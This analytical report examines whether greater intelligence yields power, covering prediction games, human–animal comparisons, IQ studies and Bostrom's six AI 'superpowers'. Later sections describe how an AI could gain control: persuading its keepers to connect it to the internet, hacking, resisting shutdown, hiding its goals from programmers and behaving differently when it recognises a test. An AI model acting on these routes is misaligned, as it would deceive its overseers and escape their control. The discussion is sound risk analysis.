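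Suppose the predictor knows that the evader is one of 1,024 programs. It can run them on the history so far, discard any that have been wrong, and choose what most of the rest would choose. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the predictor makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the game lasts. But it has to run up to 1,024 programs while the evader runs one. An evader with enough computing power can use the same method against the predictor. Hibbard concluded that the game is an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate every possible opponent always wins.

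In 2011 he turned this idea into a measure of intelligence. The measure rates an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow, as *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) explains. An agent that defeats only quick, simple programs gets a low rating.

Hibbard also simulated simpler players that keep tables of past patterns and gain or lose table space with each result. According to notes in his code, which he reprinted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, one side can end up with all the resources and keep them, but frequent random moves let the loser come back. A player can out-think an opponent only if the opponent's choices follow some pattern, so a player who tosses a fair coin every round wins half the time against any opponent, however intelligent.

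Game theorists have worked out the required advantage for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of memory states. Each state specifies the machine's next move and which state to enter after each possible reply. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proved that a polynomial advantage in size gives no benefit in the limit. If one machine has *k* states and the other has *k*² or *k*³, then as *k* grows, the average result of a long zero-sum game approaches the value of a single round between perfect players. In the predictor's game, each side's share of wins therefore approaches half.

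In this kind of guessing game, a machine needs roughly 2^*n* states or more to win every round from some point on against any *n*-state opponent. That is about a million states for a 20-state opponent and a trillion for a 40-state one.

The length of the game also matters. There are about 2^*k* × *k*^(2*k*) machines with *k* states, so a player with unlimited memory who uses the voting method above makes at most about *k* + 2*k* × log₂(*k*) mistakes. For a 100-state opponent, that is about 1,400 mistakes, which hardly matter in a million rounds. In a thousand rounds, however, this limit doesn't guarantee that the player wins any. *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* states the general result that an unlimited player can in effect predict a *k*-state machine if the game is much longer than *k* log *k* rounds. The game theorist Abraham Neyman conjectured that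 in games much shorter than that, even unlimited memory gives no advantage in the limit.

These results are consistent with the Go attacks, in which the attackers used far less computing power than their victims. The exponential computing requirement applies to beating every opponent of a given size, whereas the Go attackers had to beat only one and had a copy of it to practise on. In a real contest, information about a particular competitor may therefore help more than a large general advantage in computing power.

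A player can also try to out-think an opponent by predicting their reasoning. Suppose a naive player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock. A player who expects rock chooses paper, one who expects paper chooses scissors, and one who expects scissors chooses rock. A player who reasons one step deeper than the opponent wins, but one who reasons two steps deeper loses, as scissors does against the naive player's rock, so deep reasoning is useful only to a player who knows how deeply the opponent is thinking.

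In computer simulations of four competitive games, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) found that agents that reasoned about an opponent's beliefs, or about the opponent's beliefs about their own beliefs, clearly beat simpler agents. A third level of such reasoning added little. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) reports a similar pattern for an evader trying to escape a pursuer with a fixed depth of reasoning. As the evader reasoned more deeply, its share of wins rose from 47.5% to 53.8% and then stayed at about 53%.

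### When the better predictor does worse

In a zero-sum game, predicting an opponent correctly can't hurt a player who is free to ignore the prediction. In other games it can, if the opponent knows about it. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Swerve | Drive straight |
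|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drive straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose one driver is stubborn and always drives straight. An opponent who predicts this does best to swerve, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The stubborn driver gets 4, even though the opponent is the better predictor.

In equilibrium, two drivers who can't foresee each other's choices each drive straight half the time, and each can expect a payoff of 2. The good predictor gets only 1 against a stubborn opponent, even though swerving is the right choice once the opponent has decided. Stubbornness helps only if the other driver foresees it, because against someone who might drive straight without looking, it risks a crash.

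But a clever agent can also commit itself. It can throw its steering wheel out of the window before the other driver decides, just as a union can publicly promise its members that it will accept no pay cut. If the opponent notices in time and responds sensibly, the clever agent gets 4, but if both drivers throw out their wheels, both get 0.

Whether commitment helps an agent depends on its opponents. Suppose a quarter of them always drive straight and the rest swerve whether or not the agent commits. When both sides swerve, each gets 3. An agent that always commits averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. One that never commits averages 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. An agent that can tell the two kinds of opponent apart commits against those who will swerve and swerves against those who won't, and averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.

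Good prediction therefore helps an agent again if it can act before its opponents commit. But if opponents learn that the agent swerves for anyone who is truly stubborn, they have a reason to become stubborn before they meet it. A slower thinker who commits first can still get 4.

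## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A slower thinker can win at Chicken, but people who expect intelligence to bring power usually have a larger contest in mind, the one between humans and other species. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, wrote that humans owe their dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to their muscles or teeth. The book, *Superintelligence* (2014), adds a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The argument has three steps:

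1. Humans dominate the other species on earth.
2. They do so because their mental faculties are slightly greater.
3. So an agent whose mental faculties were much greater than ours would have much more power than we do.

Step 1 is hard to deny for apes, since they can't stop people from clearing their forests, but that is only one case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks at other cases and finds little support for the step. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but the cats still sometimes kill them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no region where the cleverest animal controlled everything else before humans arrived. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on tests of reasoning, and ravens don't dominate anything either.

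### Brains that grew without bringing power

The computer scientist Davis (2014) attacked step 2 in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Davis pointed out that brains had grown far more before humans appeared than afterwards, with no comparable gain in power. A chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly a thousand times as much as a mouse's, while a human's weighs only about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. If power depended only on brain size, the larger increase should have brought the larger gain in power.

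Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain is more than ten thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but elephants don't control the lives of mice.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the advantages Bostrom expects machines to have, such as thinking a million times faster, have little in common with the differences between mammals. This is a fair response to the elephant example, but it also weakens the original argument, because if animals are a poor guide to what machines will be like, so is human dominance over animals.

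A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes a related objection from David Chapman's book *Better without AI*. Chapman argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave humans real power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately cleverer.

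Chapman is probably right about the industrial revolution, but his claim about early humans goes too far. People had reached Australia and the Americas long before farming began, while chimpanzees never left Africa. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader took this spread as a sign of a dramatic advantage in adaptability. Another agreed and credited stone tools, clothing and fire.

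Our ancestors may have had a large effect on other animals even earlier. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied fossils from the last four million years. Large carnivores died out faster as brains grew in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Extinctions also sped up as the vegetation changed. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* suggests that cleverer hominins took over the other predators' way of life. If so, greater intelligence brought some power long before cities or writing. But the evidence is a correlation between two slow trends, and many other things changed over those four million years.

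A common reply to both Davis and Chapman is that humans crossed a threshold, where a small gain in intelligence brought a great deal of power after earlier gains had brought little. This would explain why earlier brain growth mattered so little, but it doesn't support step 3, because our having crossed one threshold doesn't show whether there is another above us. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* treats that as an open question and gives no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is.

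### Whether culture did the work

The argument depends on what the threshold was. Bostrom thinks slightly greater mental faculties helped humans mainly by letting them pass on culture better. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, Grace asked why we should then credit general intelligence, since the improvement might have been specific to storing and communicating information. In that case, the lesson for AI would be about better languages, greater bandwidth and better retrieval of facts. Grace later listed holes in the case for catastrophe, including the possibility that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence at all.

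The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the case. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory and at some games that reward unpredictable play. Humans are much better at copying one another, so useful techniques can build up over many lifetimes. Large-brained, well-educated European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know the local techniques. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats once their numbers fell too low.

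Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a version of this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, children this young should have led mainly on the social problems.

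The physical tests included following a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach something. The social tests included copying a solution after watching it, using someone's pointing gesture to find a reward, and working out what somebody was trying to do.

| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
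| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general-intelligence explanation.

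The detailed scores are less clear-cut. Using the stick was tested in a single trial, which 23% of the children and 74% of the chimpanzees passed. On the other tests of cause and effect, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Learning by watching was tested in only three trials, but without them the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tests drops from 38 percentage points to 20.

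Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to general intelligence. They also note that humans designed and gave the tests. Since the children were only two and a half, the tests can't detect an ability that develops later. If an adult plans a journey better than a chimpanzee, the reason may be schooling or further brain development.

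Culture can't be the whole explanation, because somebody has to invent what others copy. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes this point, arguing that there would be no use in imitation without innovation. A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose each generation makes *d* discoveries and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then settles at

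*d* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If each generation makes 10 discoveries and passes on half of all it knows, the stock of knowledge settles at 20 discoveries. Doubling the number of discoveries per generation raises the stock to 40, but keeping it at 10 and passing on 99% of knowledge raises the stock to 1,000.

Now suppose that knowledge also helps people make discoveries, so each generation adds another 2% of the existing stock. If people pass on 97%, losses exceed these gains and the stock settles at 1,000. If they pass on 99%, only two percentage points more, these gains exceed losses and the stock grows without limit.

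In this model, a slight mental difference can lead to an enormous difference in power, as Bostrom's step 2 requires, and it doesn't matter much whether the difference lies in inventing or in copying. But the next slight improvement, passing on 100% of knowledge instead of 99%, only speeds up growth that would have happened anyway, from 1% to 2% per generation. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so an AI system could differ from us only in speed.

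Others in that discussion replied that AI systems already learn from accumulated human culture, since a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read. So the cultural account doesn't imply that such a system would start out as helpless as a human raised by chimpanzees. But the system's human competitors can draw on the same culture. Another commenter pointed out that someone in 1950 with today's computers and code might not have got much out of a language model, because there was no internet to train it on.

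### Ability and success among people

Comparing people provides far more cases than comparing species. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined long-running studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded how they fared later. In the best of these studies, intelligence had a correlation of about 0.23 with income, 0.45 with the status of a person's job, and 0.56 with education, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

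If ability and income both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.23 means that someone who scores higher than about 98% of people on ability can expect to earn more than about 68% of people. Ability helps, but luck and other traits matter more.

The relationship may also weaken at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test they took as military conscripts. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

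Wages aren't the same as power, but studies of people who run companies and governments show something similar. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the conscription records of more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and non-cognitive ability. Psychologists had judged non-cognitive ability from an interview covering traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Five percent of a million men is 50,000, many times the number of large companies in Sweden, so most men with equally good traits never ran one.

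In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of records and found that Swedish politicians score higher than the people they represent. They also score higher than their brothers, so their advantage doesn't just reflect the families they come from.

These studies suggest that leaders tend to be clever but are seldom the cleverest people available. However, the studies don't separate the ability to gain power from the desire for it. A brilliant mathematician who never runs for parliament lowers the correlation between intelligence and office, but we can't infer from her absence how she would have done as a candidate. An agent with her ability who wanted power might do much better than the average clever person. The studies also cover only men in a single peaceful country, where people don't gain office by military force.

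Test scores are also limited as evidence against Bostrom because his 2009 essay includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom in intelligence, and a conscript's test measures little of these. Under this definition, a chief executive's persuasiveness is part of his intelligence, so the link between intelligence and power should be stronger than the link between test scores and power.

### Authority, trust and groups

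In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that intelligence and power are only weakly linked, even among the most powerful people. He attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. For example, he argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he is the best strategist in the country. Patel thinks games such as Go mislead us because they are designed to involve only strategy and no authority.

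He argues that developers currently make systems more capable by training them on valuable work such as coding, and that skill at this work isn't closely tied to power. He doesn't deny that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can, by hiring the physicists. She considers intelligence necessary for power but not sufficient, since people also need courage and goals. Computers, she argues, don't need courage, and will receive goals by default. Hiring does show that intelligence is useful to rulers. It also supports Patel, though, because the physicists work for the ruler and not the other way round.

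Patel thinks intelligence benefits groups more than the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. One explanation is that clever people also help their neighbours, by cooperating more and inventing things that others can use.

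The evidence about nations is much weaker than the evidence about individuals. Much of the research relies on estimates of national IQ by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had no test data for more than half of its countries and filled the gaps with figures from neighbouring ones. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) reviewed the literature and arrived at about 82. Even accurate figures wouldn't show whether higher scores lead to wealth or result from it, because wealth pays for schools and good nutrition, which both raise test scores.

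Patel's example doesn't depend on IQ data, since nobody doubts that Britain had more engineers than most countries. He concludes that firms run by AI systems will outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, not that one system will out-think the world. A reader of his essay objected that this distinction may not last, because thousands of near-identical copies of one system could work towards the same goal without the politics and persuasion that people need to combine their different talents.

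This would give the copies cohesion, but not authority over anyone else. They would still need people to obey them in order to use a country's army or courts. People might give them this authority gradually, as when a company lets a system set prices, then choose suppliers, then decide whom to hire. The system would then hold power without having outwitted anyone to get it. The risk to humans could be just as great, but for a different reason than the one Bostrom gives.

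### Small differences and large ones

Defenders of the link between intelligence and power can reply that all these people are too similar in intelligence to test it. In its reply to Davis, MIRI points out that a single generation of ordinary genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, so deliberate design might go much further. If AI systems differ from people by far more than Einstein differed from his neighbours, a weak correlation among humans may be a poor guide to how much power those systems would gain.

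A correlation does depend on how much people differ. In standardised units, the 0.23 between intelligence and income means that each standard deviation of ability adds 0.23 of a standard deviation of income on average. Everything else that affects income then has a standard deviation of about 0.97, because 0.23² + 0.97² is about 1. Now suppose that ability varied ten times as much while the other influences stayed the same. The correlation would be

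2.3 ÷ √(2.3² + 0.97²) ≈ 0.92

Intelligence would then almost determine income, although each unit of it would be worth exactly as much as before.

A low correlation among people is therefore compatible with a decisive advantage for a much more intelligent agent. The calculation doesn't show that such an agent would have one, because it assumes that each extra unit of ability is worth as much as the last. The Swedish wages suggest that this assumption may already fail among humans. The value of extra intelligence could also rise steeply at some higher level, as it may have done when hominins began to accumulate knowledge. Neither the studies of people nor the comparison with apes covers agents much more intelligent than humans.

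Human history shows that very large advantages can be decisive, but these have mostly been advantages in knowledge and equipment. MIRI imagines a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all the knowledge and technology of the 21st century, and who could conceivably become dominant there. The traveller would be no cleverer than the people he met. An agent could get a similar advantage from intelligence only if it could turn thinking into new technology fast enough, which depends on how much of the work of developing technology is thinking.

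### What more thinking can't do

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked what extra intelligence is worth when other things are in short supply. By analogy, a third baker adds little to a bakery with no idle oven. Amodei named several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including that some systems are inherently unpredictable and some experiments take a fixed time.

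In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. The number of useful days is then

2 × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

A weather forecast is useful for about 20 days if its starting error is a thousandth of the acceptable error. Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster can correct mistakes in the model, but once the model is right, only better measurement can extend the forecast.

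In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks in human affairs have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance, and that people already perform close to this limit. One of their examples is forecasting political events such as elections. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but attribute this to speed.

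oliviahelens answers that people may mistake a human limit for a natural one. In predicting the shapes of proteins, she writes, humans levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%. She doubts that anyone can tell from a position of lesser understanding how random the world is. The protein example is a good one, but a protein's shape follows from physics and hardly varies, while an election depends on what millions of people decide and on which scandals break the week before.

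Luck also averages out when an agent can use a small advantage many times, as in Christiano's race with many stages. A trader who is right 55% of the time, like Alder's analysts, and always stakes the same amount has about a 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. Irreducible error therefore protects a competitor better in a single war or election than in a market with daily trading.

Experiments limit the speed of research even when their results are easy to understand. Davis had argued that all a faster machine does is save time, since a slower one can do the same things eventually. MIRI answered that saving time is the advantage that matters in a contest, but granted that building a particle accelerator might hold a project up more than any lack of thinking speed. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor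 of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the experiments would still take a year, so the project would go only ten times as fast. If the experiments took five of the ten years, it would go only twice as fast.

Amodei's own forecast for biology was also about tenfold, with powerful AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thought many obstacles would limit intelligence at first, but that AI would increasingly get around them, for instance by designing more informative experiments or replacing some with simulations. In the example, halving the time spent on experiments would help more than any further increase in thinking speed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* makes a similar argument about a system that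 improves its own intelligence, saying that the system's progress depends on how hard the underlying tasks are to improve.

Materials matter in the same way. A system that designs a better computer chip still needs a factory to make it, and the factory needs land, machines and electricity. Intelligence can reduce how much of each the system needs. But if a competitor owns the only suitable factory, a perfect design may just increase what the competitor can charge.

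Other people are the hardest limit to assess. A new medicine needs volunteers for trials and a regulator's approval, and a new railway needs the land of people who may not want to sell. Amodei lists such constraints, but he has in mind a system that wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone. Arguments about catastrophe concern a system that might be willing to do either. People's refusal could still hinder such a system, but the system could try to deceive, pay or threaten them.

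Narayanan and Kapoor stress that these people would have AI systems of their own. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that humans get their power from technology. In their view, there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. oliviahelens objects that this is true only by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. She points to chess, where a human and a computer together once seemed stronger than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing left to contribute.

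The outcome of a struggle for resources also depends on which side the computer helps. A weak chess player with a strong engine can match another engine by copying his engine's moves, even if he doesn't understand them. He is at a serious disadvantage only if he has no engine of similar strength, or if his engine chooses moves to help his opponent win.

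## Which cognitive abilities help an agent gain power

A strong chess engine can win games for a weak player, but it can't earn the entry fee for a tournament or persuade anyone to play. Bostrom thought that no familiar score would show which abilities bring power. Even if we knew that a future AI system had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote in *Superintelligence*, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might only have a bundle of tricks for answering test questions. He therefore listed six tasks that matter in a struggle for control, and he says a system has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

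### The six superpowers

**Intelligence amplification** is skill at making minds work better, including one's own. It includes AI programming and research on improving human thinking. It makes the agent more capable but doesn't give it money or territory. The agent also needs computers to run its experiments, and someone else usually owns them.

**Strategizing** means planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. It helps an agent make better use of what it already has. A general with a brilliant plan still needs soldiers who will follow it and scouts who report accurately.

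**Social manipulation** is skill at understanding and persuading people. An agent can use it to gain their labour, money, votes or permission. Bostrom's examples include an AI system on an isolated computer that persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet. The agent needs people who will listen, but not necessarily many. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites the researcher Kaj Sotala's warning that manipulating a handful of people could be catastrophic if they held positions of power.

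**Hacking** is finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. An agent can use it to gain computing power, steal money, and control machines such as military robots. For it to work, other people only need to leave flaws in their software and not notice the intruder in time.

**Technology research** produces designs for things such as weapons and surveillance systems, but building them takes laboratories, factories and materials. Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI system designs new molecules, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks a person into combining them. Only the design work takes superhuman intelligence, but the scenario also assumes that the laboratories fill the order.

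**Economic productivity** is skill at intellectual work that people will pay for. It earns money, which can buy anything that is for sale. The agent needs customers, and courts or customs that let it keep its earnings. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* doubted that a trading system could make much more than several billion dollars without buying and running companies, which takes other skills.

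*Don't Fear the Reaper* notes that some of these superpowers closely match what Bostrom calls instrumental values, which are things useful for almost any goal. For example, intelligence amplification corresponds to cognitive enhancement, and technology research to technological perfection. An agent good at these tasks would therefore probably have a reason to keep improving at them, whatever its final goal.

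### Why Bostrom compares the agent with everyone else combined

An agent without opponents can take as long as it likes to acquire whatever it lacks, so its level of ability matters little once it has passed some minimum. Bostrom thinks this minimum is low, and suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have passed it 20,000 years ago, if we imagine them as united and patient.

But an invention gives an agent no lead over rivals who invent just as much. Bostrom therefore says that an agent has a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its capabilities substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined. A laboratory that did 30% of the world's research might be far ahead of any other laboratory, but if the others pooled their results, they would have more than twice as many inventions. A laboratory that did 70% would have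 more than all the others combined. Since two agents can't both do more than half, Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time.

The conclusion fits hacking, strategizing and social manipulation less well, because these skills don't add up in the same way. A thousand mediocre safe-crackers may all fail to open a safe that one expert can open, and a second expert may not be able to open any safe that the first can't. Bostrom mentions narrower comparisons for these skills, with security experts for hacking, strategic rivals for strategizing, and the people the agent wants to influence for social manipulation. A swindler, for example, can succeed by fooling one person who can sign the cheque, even if he is less persuasive than the rest of humanity combined.

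An agent can also be dangerous without being superior to the whole world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to threaten a catastrophe, such as hundreds of millions of deaths, even if the agent could never take over the world. How much ability that requires depends on how well the targets are defended. A country with good vaccines and disease monitoring can withstand a biological attack that would devastate a country without them.

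### Comparing the six

The ratings below are this report's, not Bostrom's. They are based on how these skills work among people and companies today, and some of the limits might not apply to an agent with a large enough lead.

| Ability | Does it yield resources directly? | Does it produce other abilities? | Can a competitor buy or copy it? | Does it work without others' consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
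| Intelligence amplification | No | Yes, potentially all of them | Partly, by hiring researchers or stealing code | Yes, if the agent already has the computers |
| Strategizing | No | Indirectly, by showing which to acquire | Partly, since advisers are for hire but good judgment is hard to recognise | Planning does, but carrying out the plan often doesn't |
| Social manipulation | Yes: labour, money, permission | Yes, by recruiting people who have them | Partly, since money buys publicists but not a long-standing reputation | No, though the consent may rest on a lie |
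| Hacking | Yes: computing power, money, data | Somewhat, through stolen software and secrets | Yes, and defenders can also repair the flaw | Yes, until somebody notices |
| Technology research | No, only designs | Yes, through better tools | Often, by studying the finished product | Designing does, but manufacturing usually doesn't |
| Economic productivity | Yes: money | Yes, by paying for them | Yes, by hiring the same workers or renting the same AI system | No, it needs customers |

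Hacking is the only one of the six abilities that both yields resources directly and needs nobody's consent. That makes it attractive to an agent that others distrust, but the agent can often easily lose what it gains. A bank may reverse a transfer, and the owner of a hijacked computer can unplug it. Money that customers pay willingly is much safer because the law protects the agent's claim to it.

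The fourth column matters most in a long contest. A company whose lead comes from an AI system will lose it in a month if rivals can rent the same system by then. A lead in strategizing may last longer because outsiders can't easily tell a good plan from a lucky one, so they don't know whom to hire.

No row has a favourable answer in every column, so an agent that relies on one superpower will usually need some competence in the others. Bostrom makes a similar point about engineering. A system that excelled at technology research might also have to work out what its users meant, deal with unexpected faults and procure materials, which may be impossible without a wide range of other abilities.

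### Whether intelligence amplification matters most

Intelligence amplification is the strongest candidate for the most useful of these abilities. Bostrom argues that a system with enough of it could build any mental skill it lacked, including empathy and political judgment. He uses this to dispute the common picture of an AI system as a brilliant nerd who will never understand people. The system might start out that way, because improving AI draws on mathematics and programming, but it could learn to understand people later.

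A reader of *Superintelligence 8* replied that other superpowers could do the same job. A superbly persuasive system could get human AI researchers to improve it. A system with a lot of money could hire them using only ordinary social skills, and it could get the money by working or by hacking. Bostrom himself allows for something like this, since a good strategist might manoeuvre researchers into choosing to work on it.

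But these routes have different weaknesses. Hired researchers can quit, talk to journalists or accept a better offer from a rival. They would also have to examine an AI system to improve it, and might discover plans it wanted to hide. Good researchers are scarce, so an agent that tries to hire most of them will drive up their pay. A system that improves itself avoids these problems, but it still has to get computers by earning, stealing or asking for them.

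Amplification also doesn't give an agent all the knowledge it needs. Another reader pointed out that companies and armies keep much of their knowledge secret and share it only as trust grows, and that learning by trial and error takes time. A system that redesigned itself might even have to relearn skills it already had. The reader concluded that it would make sense for such a system to learn what it needed for amplification first and leave the rest for later. A competing project could use the delay to catch up.

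Hanson has a more basic objection, which Brundage quotes in a review of Bostrom's book. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. If he is right, an agent can't become better at everything by improving a single part of its intelligence. If a job draws equally on ten modules, making one module twice as fast shortens the job by only 5%. Making all ten twice as fast halves the time, but that takes ten separate improvements, and different people may be best at making each one.

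This is a good reason to doubt that one agent would quickly improve beyond everyone else, but a weaker reason to doubt that amplification is valuable, since ten improvements are still worth having. Much depends on how strongly progress in AI speeds up further progress, which is an empirical question.

Amplification seems most valuable to an agent that already has plenty of computing power and time. An agent without them may do better to start by earning money or persuading people. Amplification comes early in Bostrom's takeover scenario, but that scenario starts in a research project whose staff supply the computers and do most of the early work.

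### Abilities that make the six usable

A superpower is of little use to an agent that doesn't see what it could gain by using it. Arbital's list of advanced agent properties includes several abilities that an agent needs in order to see what it could gain from the six superpowers.

One such ability is "big-picture strategic awareness", which is an agent's knowledge of the general facts about the world, and its own place in it, that affect its plans. For an AI system, this includes knowing that it has an off switch and that the internet connects to many more computers. Arbital suggests that a system could roughly understand such facts well before it had detailed knowledge of subjects like internet security. It might then have a reason to avoid being switched off before it had any good way to do so, and people might catch its first clumsy attempts.

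Another useful ability is planning across domains. An agent that plans works backwards from an outcome it wants to an action that would lead there, and the steps may require knowledge of different fields. A restaurant owner who wants more customers may realise that they would come if the bus stopped nearby, that the council decides where buses stop, and that a councillor is worried about the next election. Arbital contrasts this with the abilities of bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

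An AI system needs both awareness and planning to resist being switched off, because it must know that it has an off switch and plan how to keep it from being used. According to Arbital, the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown therefore begins when a system has both abilities.

The third ability is modelling other minds, which lets an agent foresee that others may get in its way. An AI system, for example, might foresee that its programmers would change its goals if they knew what it intended. That would give it a reason to conceal its goals. Without such foresight, an agent may do brilliant work and lose the benefit, like an engineer who invents a superb battery but never considers that a rival will read the patent.

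A program that can break into any bank, but only when somebody types in the bank's name, may have the hacking superpower. Yet it will never steal anything on its own, because it doesn't know what money is for. The same could be true of a system with a superpower in technology research or economic productivity. It is harder to imagine for strategizing and social manipulation, since excelling at those requires planning or understanding people.

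The program's users can supply what it lacks. An intelligence agency that already had a plan could choose which banks to attack, and its rivals would have good reason to be afraid. But the power would belong to the agency, not the program. AI systems would need awareness and plans of their own to take control themselves, but not for people to misuse them.

### What evaluators and developers look for

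*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of nine abilities to test when checking whether an AI system is dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates systems in seven areas. The table matches both lists with Bostrom's, although the categories don't correspond exactly.

| Bostrom's superpowers | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* |
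|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI development | Uncontrolled AI research and development |
| Strategizing | Political strategy; long-horizon planning | Strategic deception and scheming (in part) |
| Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Persuasion and manipulation; strategic deception and scheming |
| Hacking | Cyber-offence | Cyber offence |
| Technology research | Weapons acquisition | Biological and chemical risks |
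| Economic productivity | None | None |
| None | Situational awareness; self-proliferation | Self-replication; collusion |

Situational awareness here includes a system's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used for real work. This matters especially to evaluators because a system that recognises a test can behave differently during it. Self-proliferation includes a system's escaping the computer environment where its developers run it. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for escaping, although he expects hacking or persuasion to make it possible.

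Both evaluation lists limit technology research to weapons. This makes sense for people who want to prevent harm, since a better solar panel threatens nobody directly. But an agent could also gain a lot of power from harmless inventions, as the owners of many large companies have.

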